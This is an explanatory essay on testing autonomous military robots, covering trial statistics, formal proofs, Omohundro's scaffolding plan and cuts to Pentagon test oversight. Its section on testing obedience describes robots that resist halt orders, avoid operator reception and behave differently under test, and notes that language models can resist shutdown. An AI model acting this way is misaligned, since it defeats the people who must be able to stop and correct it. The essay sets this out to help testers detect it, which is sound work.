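1. *Turn each requirement into a measurable claim.* "The gun obeys stop orders" becomes "the gun stops firing within one second in at least 99% of cases, even when the link loses a third of its messages". If nobody can write such a claim, the requirement isn't finished.
2. *Choose scenarios.* Six conditions, such as light, weather and jamming, with four settings each give 4,096 combinations. Testers can cover every pair of settings in about 20 runs, although they may then miss a fault that needs three conditions at once.
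3. *Simulate.* A simulator can run thousands of scenarios cheaply, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the road.
4. *Test on a range.* Testers repeat some of the simulated scenarios with the real robot. If it needs 8.5 metres to stop and the simulator predicted 7.2, they correct the simulator and run the simulations again.
5. *Test with real operators.* These should be ordinary trained soldiers, who are tired and have other robots to watch, rather than the engineers who built the screen.
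6. *Field with limits.* The robot might first work unarmed, in daylight and on one road.
7. *Monitor.* The unit logs every halt, shot and near miss, and compares them with what the tests predicted.
8. *Retest after every change.* This includes new software, a new camera and new enemy tactics.

Retesting matters most for software that learns. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, argues that nobody can permanently certify a machine that learns, because its behaviour depends on its experience. Even if the robot doesn't learn in the field, two training runs on the same data can produce different classifiers, and shrinking a classifier to fit the robot's computer can change it further. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells testers to account for both effects. The safest course is to test the exact version soldiers will use.

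The manual also requires a set of test data that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. Otherwise developers could tune the classifier to the test, perhaps without meaning to, and a good score would be weak evidence that it works in new situations.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the gun may make an unintended engagement in fewer than 1 of 10,000 uses, where a use is one thirty-minute authorisation. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of n uses without a failure is 0.9999ⁿ. Testers want this chance to be at most 5%, so that a gun this bad would seldom pass:

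0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

A handy approximation is three divided by the failure rate. If the gun fails once, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one failure as well as none:

0.9999ⁿ + n × 0.0001 × 0.9999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

n ≈ 47,000

With two failures, the testers need about 63,000 trials. In each case they can claim the result "with 95% confidence", meaning that a gun at or above the limit would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular gun is safe.

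Testers have to choose the number of trials before the test starts. If they plan 30,000 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 47,000, a bad gun gets a second chance to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

A gun also has to be much better than the requirement to be likely to pass. One that fails once in 20,000 uses, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At one failure in 100,000 uses, the chance is 74%.

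Even this demanding requirement may be too weak. If 100 guns are each used 16 times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 uses would produce an unintended engagement about every six days. The official should therefore ask how many failures to expect across the whole fleet in a year.

Thirty thousand half-hour uses take 15,000 hours. Ten guns tested for eight hours a day would need more than six months, and testing would have to start again after a substantial software update. Small test programmes provide far less evidence. The X-62A programme made 21 test flights, and even if all of them had been flawless, they would show only that fewer than about 13% of flights go wrong.

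Simulation can supply failure data, but the data describe the simulated gun, which may fail more or less often than the real one. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, acknowledges that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible. It therefore calls for simulation, provided that testers keep comparing the predictions with the results of physical tests.

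Testers can check less demanding claims on a test range. To show that the gun obeys at least 99% of stop orders, they need 299 successful stops in a row, which they could complete in a few days.

### Trials that resemble use

The calculation assumes that the trials are representative of the conditions in which the gun will be used. Suppose the gun makes an unintended engagement once in 1,000 uses in fog and once in a million in clear air. If 1% of the trials take place in fog, it fails about once in 91,000 trials and has a 72% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the army then uses it in a valley that has fog one day in five, it fails about once in 5,000 uses, twice as often as the requirement allows.

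The testers were honest and their arithmetic is correct, but they could have noticed the problem by reporting results for each condition separately. Only 300 of their trials took place in fog, and that many trials without a failure show only that the failure rate in fog is below 1 in 100.

Separate results don't solve the problem of an enemy who adapts. Testers choose scenarios that they expect to be common or important, while an enemy looks for the ones in which the gun fails. Suppose the gun mistakes a friendly drone for a hostile one only when the two fly close together, low and from the direction of the sun. By chance this might happen once in 50,000 uses, and the gun would have a 55% chance of passing the test. An enemy who discovers the weakness can create those conditions every sunny morning. The enemy could then trick a gun with excellent test results into hitting friends or civilians,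 which is the kind of incident Senator Gallego warned about.

Ilachinski noted in 2017 that the Pentagon's directive required weapons to work against adaptive adversaries, but that its test practices did not cover this. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook now includes adversarial testing, in which a team of experts gets time, equipment and some knowledge of the gun, and tries to make it fail. The testers can learn how much effort a failure took, but they cannot calculate a failure rate from it. An enemy with two years may still find a failure that the team missed in two weeks.

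### What a proof can establish

Engineers can sometimes replace trials with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system always obeys a rule. This works best for small components. Suppose the controller that switches the gun on and off has four modes, two link states (connected or lost) and a timer that counts down from 1,800 seconds. The controller then has about 14,400 possible states. The rule to prove is that the trigger circuit is never live when the time is up, the link is down or a stop order is in force.

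A computer starts from the controller's initial state and applies every possible event, such as a tick of the clock, an order or a lost signal. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no new states. If none of these states breaks the rule, no sequence of events in the model can break it, including sequences that no tester would think to try. The method is therefore well suited to finding race conditions like the one that apparently sent the Fire Scout towards Washington.

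Engineers have no such proof that the gun never fires at a friendly drone, because they would first need an exact definition of a friendly drone in terms of camera pixels, and nobody knows how to write one. They may be able to prove that making a certain picture 2% brighter doesn't change the classifier's answer, but this wouldn't show that the answer was right.

Even a proof about a small component can mislead. The rule may be wrong, for example because it omits a case in which the gun should stop. The hardware may also differ from the model. If heat welds a switch shut, current keeps flowing even though the controller correctly signals the gun to stop.

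The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, can also introduce faults. Omohundro recounts how Ken Thompson, co-creator of the UNIX operating system, described a corrupted compiler that would insert a hidden way into UNIX. It would also copy this trick into later versions of itself, leaving no trace in the code that programmers read. A proof that this code was correct would not reveal the intrusion. Omohundro proposes verifying every level, starting with proof-checking programs short enough for people to check by hand.

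### The Scaffolding Strategy

Omohundro builds his Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy on such proofs. He compares it to how ancient builders made stone arches. A finished arch is stable but a half-built one collapses, so the builders put up a wooden form, laid the stones over it and removed the wood at the end.

The first autonomous systems in his plan would have severe limits, and engineers could prove that the systems stay within them. Each system would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions and improve itself only in ways that keep these limits intact. It would also shut itself down if anything in its environment went outside a narrow range. People would use these systems to model human values and to write safety proofs for more powerful successors with fewer limits.

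The case for the strategy is that these limits hold even if the utility function is badly written, so a robot that cannot acquire more computers or prevent its own shutdown can do less damage. Ordinary software development also has a poor record. In 1996 a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket exploded shortly after takeoff because its software tried to convert a 64-bit number that was too large to fit in 16 bits. A proof could have ruled out this error for any flight in which the number stayed below a stated maximum.

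That condition is also the main objection, because a proof covers only the model, not the battlefield. Engineers can state the maximum speed a rocket should reach, but they can't list everything that may happen on a shelled road. Omohundro expects that safety limits for uncontrolled settings will be hard to define and will probably require intelligent systems. His precaution would also cause problems in war, since smoke, jamming and explosions would keep pushing the environment outside any narrow range, and an enemy could create these conditions to stop the robot.

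The comparison with an arch also has a weakness. Builders can see whether an arch stands once they remove the wooden supports, but designers who remove a limit from an armed robot may not discover for months that they needed it. A collapse destroys only one arch, whereas later systems may inherit a faulty definition of "civilian" from the first, along with the proofs.

Competition makes matters worse. Omohundro writes that safe systems need more resources than harmful ones just to keep up, because harmful ones have no safety limits to slow them down. By his account of the arms race, militaries will be tempted to skip the scaffolding.

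The strategy is a sensible way to order the work on the supply robot, though it can't prove that the whole robot is safe. Engineers can first prove that the stop logic, time limit and map boundary work, then let the army relax other limits only after the robot has performed well within them.

### Testing whether the robot obeys

The Pentagon's manual tells testers to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks and how quickly it responds to its users. These measurements are a good start, but they don't detect a robot that obeys most orders and avoids receiving the rest.

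Testers should order the robot to halt at difficult moments: in the middle of a sharp turn, during a software restart, while the gun is firing, and just as the safety filter takes over from the main controller. They should also compare its responses to halt orders given one minute before it reaches the platoon with its responses to orders given at random times. A robot that weighs the order against completing its delivery has the strongest incentive to keep driving when it has almost arrived.

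To find out whether the robot avoids its operator, testers can let it choose between a road with good reception and a valley with none. If it always takes the valley, it may have another reason, such as a smoother surface. The testers then put a transmitter in the valley and jam the signal on the road. If the robot switches to the road, it is probably avoiding reception.

To test how the robot handles conflicting orders, one tester tells it to proceed while another tells it to halt, with each message arriving first in half of the trials. The robot should halt every time. Testers should also replay old messages, use cancelled keys and have a sergeant give orders reserved for the operator.

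A link can degrade as well as go dead, so testers should delay messages, duplicate them, deliver them in the wrong order and cut the link for anything from a second to an hour. They need to pay particular attention to the moment when the link returns, because the robot may then be partway through its lost-link routine.

In some of these trials on a closed range, the testers should disconnect the separate stop circuit and keep people well away. When connected, the circuit cuts the power whether or not the main software would have obeyed the stop command, so it can hide software that resists being stopped. The testers should then test the circuit separately.

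The hardest problem is a robot that behaves differently when people test it, which can happen without any intent to deceive. A controller trained on one range may have learned to associate halting with that range's buildings. A language model may also recognise the standard wording of a test, and the wording of an instruction is already known to affect how often such models resist shutdown.

Testers can remove obvious clues that the robot is being tested, vary the place and wording of the orders, and order unannounced halts during ordinary missions where stopping is safe. They can then compare halts on the range with halts on missions. Suppose the robot stops late in none of 600 halts on the range and in 6 of 600 on missions. If it were equally likely to stop late in both places, the chance that all six late halts would fall on missions would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. This is enough to justify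 an investigation, although a worse radio link on missions could also explain the difference.

American testers have little official guidance for the robots that most need these tests. The Department of Defense excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI from its 2024 manual until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore would not cover a supply robot that learned its routes by trial and error, or one that interprets orders with a language model.

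### Who checks the tests in the United States

A manufacturer or military programme under pressure to deliver has a reason to make its tests easy. Congress therefore created the independent office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after the M16 rifle failed in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air defence gun failed in tests. The office oversees operational testing. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that this testing assesses whether a weapon is useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications.

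On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Counts of the earlier staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. The entries in a table add up to 89 posts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The table shows 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026.

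The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had been cancelled or merged, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. In February 2026, however, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier of acquisition", a pathway that skips some of the usual steps to field weapons sooner. Staff told GAO that the services could use this pathway to avoid certain tests. Staff also said they had to cover more programmes and subjects they didn't know well. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps, a concern for robots that depend on a radio link.

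Hegseth argued that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops, and he estimated savings of $300 million a year. His argument has some merit, because soldiers can die while waiting for a useful robot, and GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. DOT&E's annual report supports the move to faster fielding and proposes combining the manufacturer's, developers' and operational tests, so that testers find faults early, when they are cheaper to fix.

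Critics reply that the cuts make it more likely that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults. In a letter written with Representative Donald Norcross, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complains that the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts. GAO's audit found evidence of lost capacity and greater risk, but it ended about a year after the order, too soon to tell whether more faulty weapons have reached soldiers.

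The public can also check less than before. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the office removed all its public reports from the website. The Pentagon says adversaries could use AI to combine the unclassified details into a map of American weaknesses, according to the news site Lebanon24, which cites Responsible Statecraft. This is a real danger, but Warren and Norcross point out that the law requires an unclassified version of the annual report.

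*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is easier to plan before a system is deployed.

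The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may make testing even less independent. According to the National Law Review, a joint task force for autonomous warfare is to handle operational testing as well as training and deployment, and the Senate committee's bill would give a robotics command its own authority over operational tests. An organisation that has to field robots quickly would then also judge whether they were ready. The bill's future was uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). But Vincent reports that the November 30 memo from the command's planners says Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

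The need for speed is a good reason to test earlier and share data. But software that changes every few weeks gives independent testers more to check, so speed is a poor reason to have fewer of them.

### What the approving official should ask for

The supply robot's gun would probably be exempt from the Pentagon's two senior reviews, so a less senior official may have to decide with little outside help. That official should ask for:

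- every requirement, the measurable claim that represents it and the result, including requirements that nobody managed to test;
- the number of trials and failures, the number of trials planned beforehand, and the reason for leaving out any result;
- the expected number of unintended engagements a year for the whole fleet;
- a comparison of the test conditions with the place where the robot will work, with separate results for conditions such as fog, darkness and jamming;
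- evidence that the simulator correctly predicted range tests that engineers had not used to adjust it;
- a report from the team that tried to make the robot fail, with the time, knowledge and equipment it needed;
- the assumptions behind each proof in plain language, and the name of the person who checked them on the real machine;
- the slowest halt and cease-fire times as well as the averages, at awkward moments and over bad links, with the separate stop circuit connected and disconnected;
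- results from ordinary operators with a normal workload, including the mistakes they failed to notice;
- the exact hardware and software versions tested, and a rule for which changes require which new tests;
- the limits for the first deployment, the person who will monitor it, and the number of failures at which the army will withdraw the robot;
- a written opinion from a tester who does not answer to the programme's manager, including any disagreement with the recommendation to approve.
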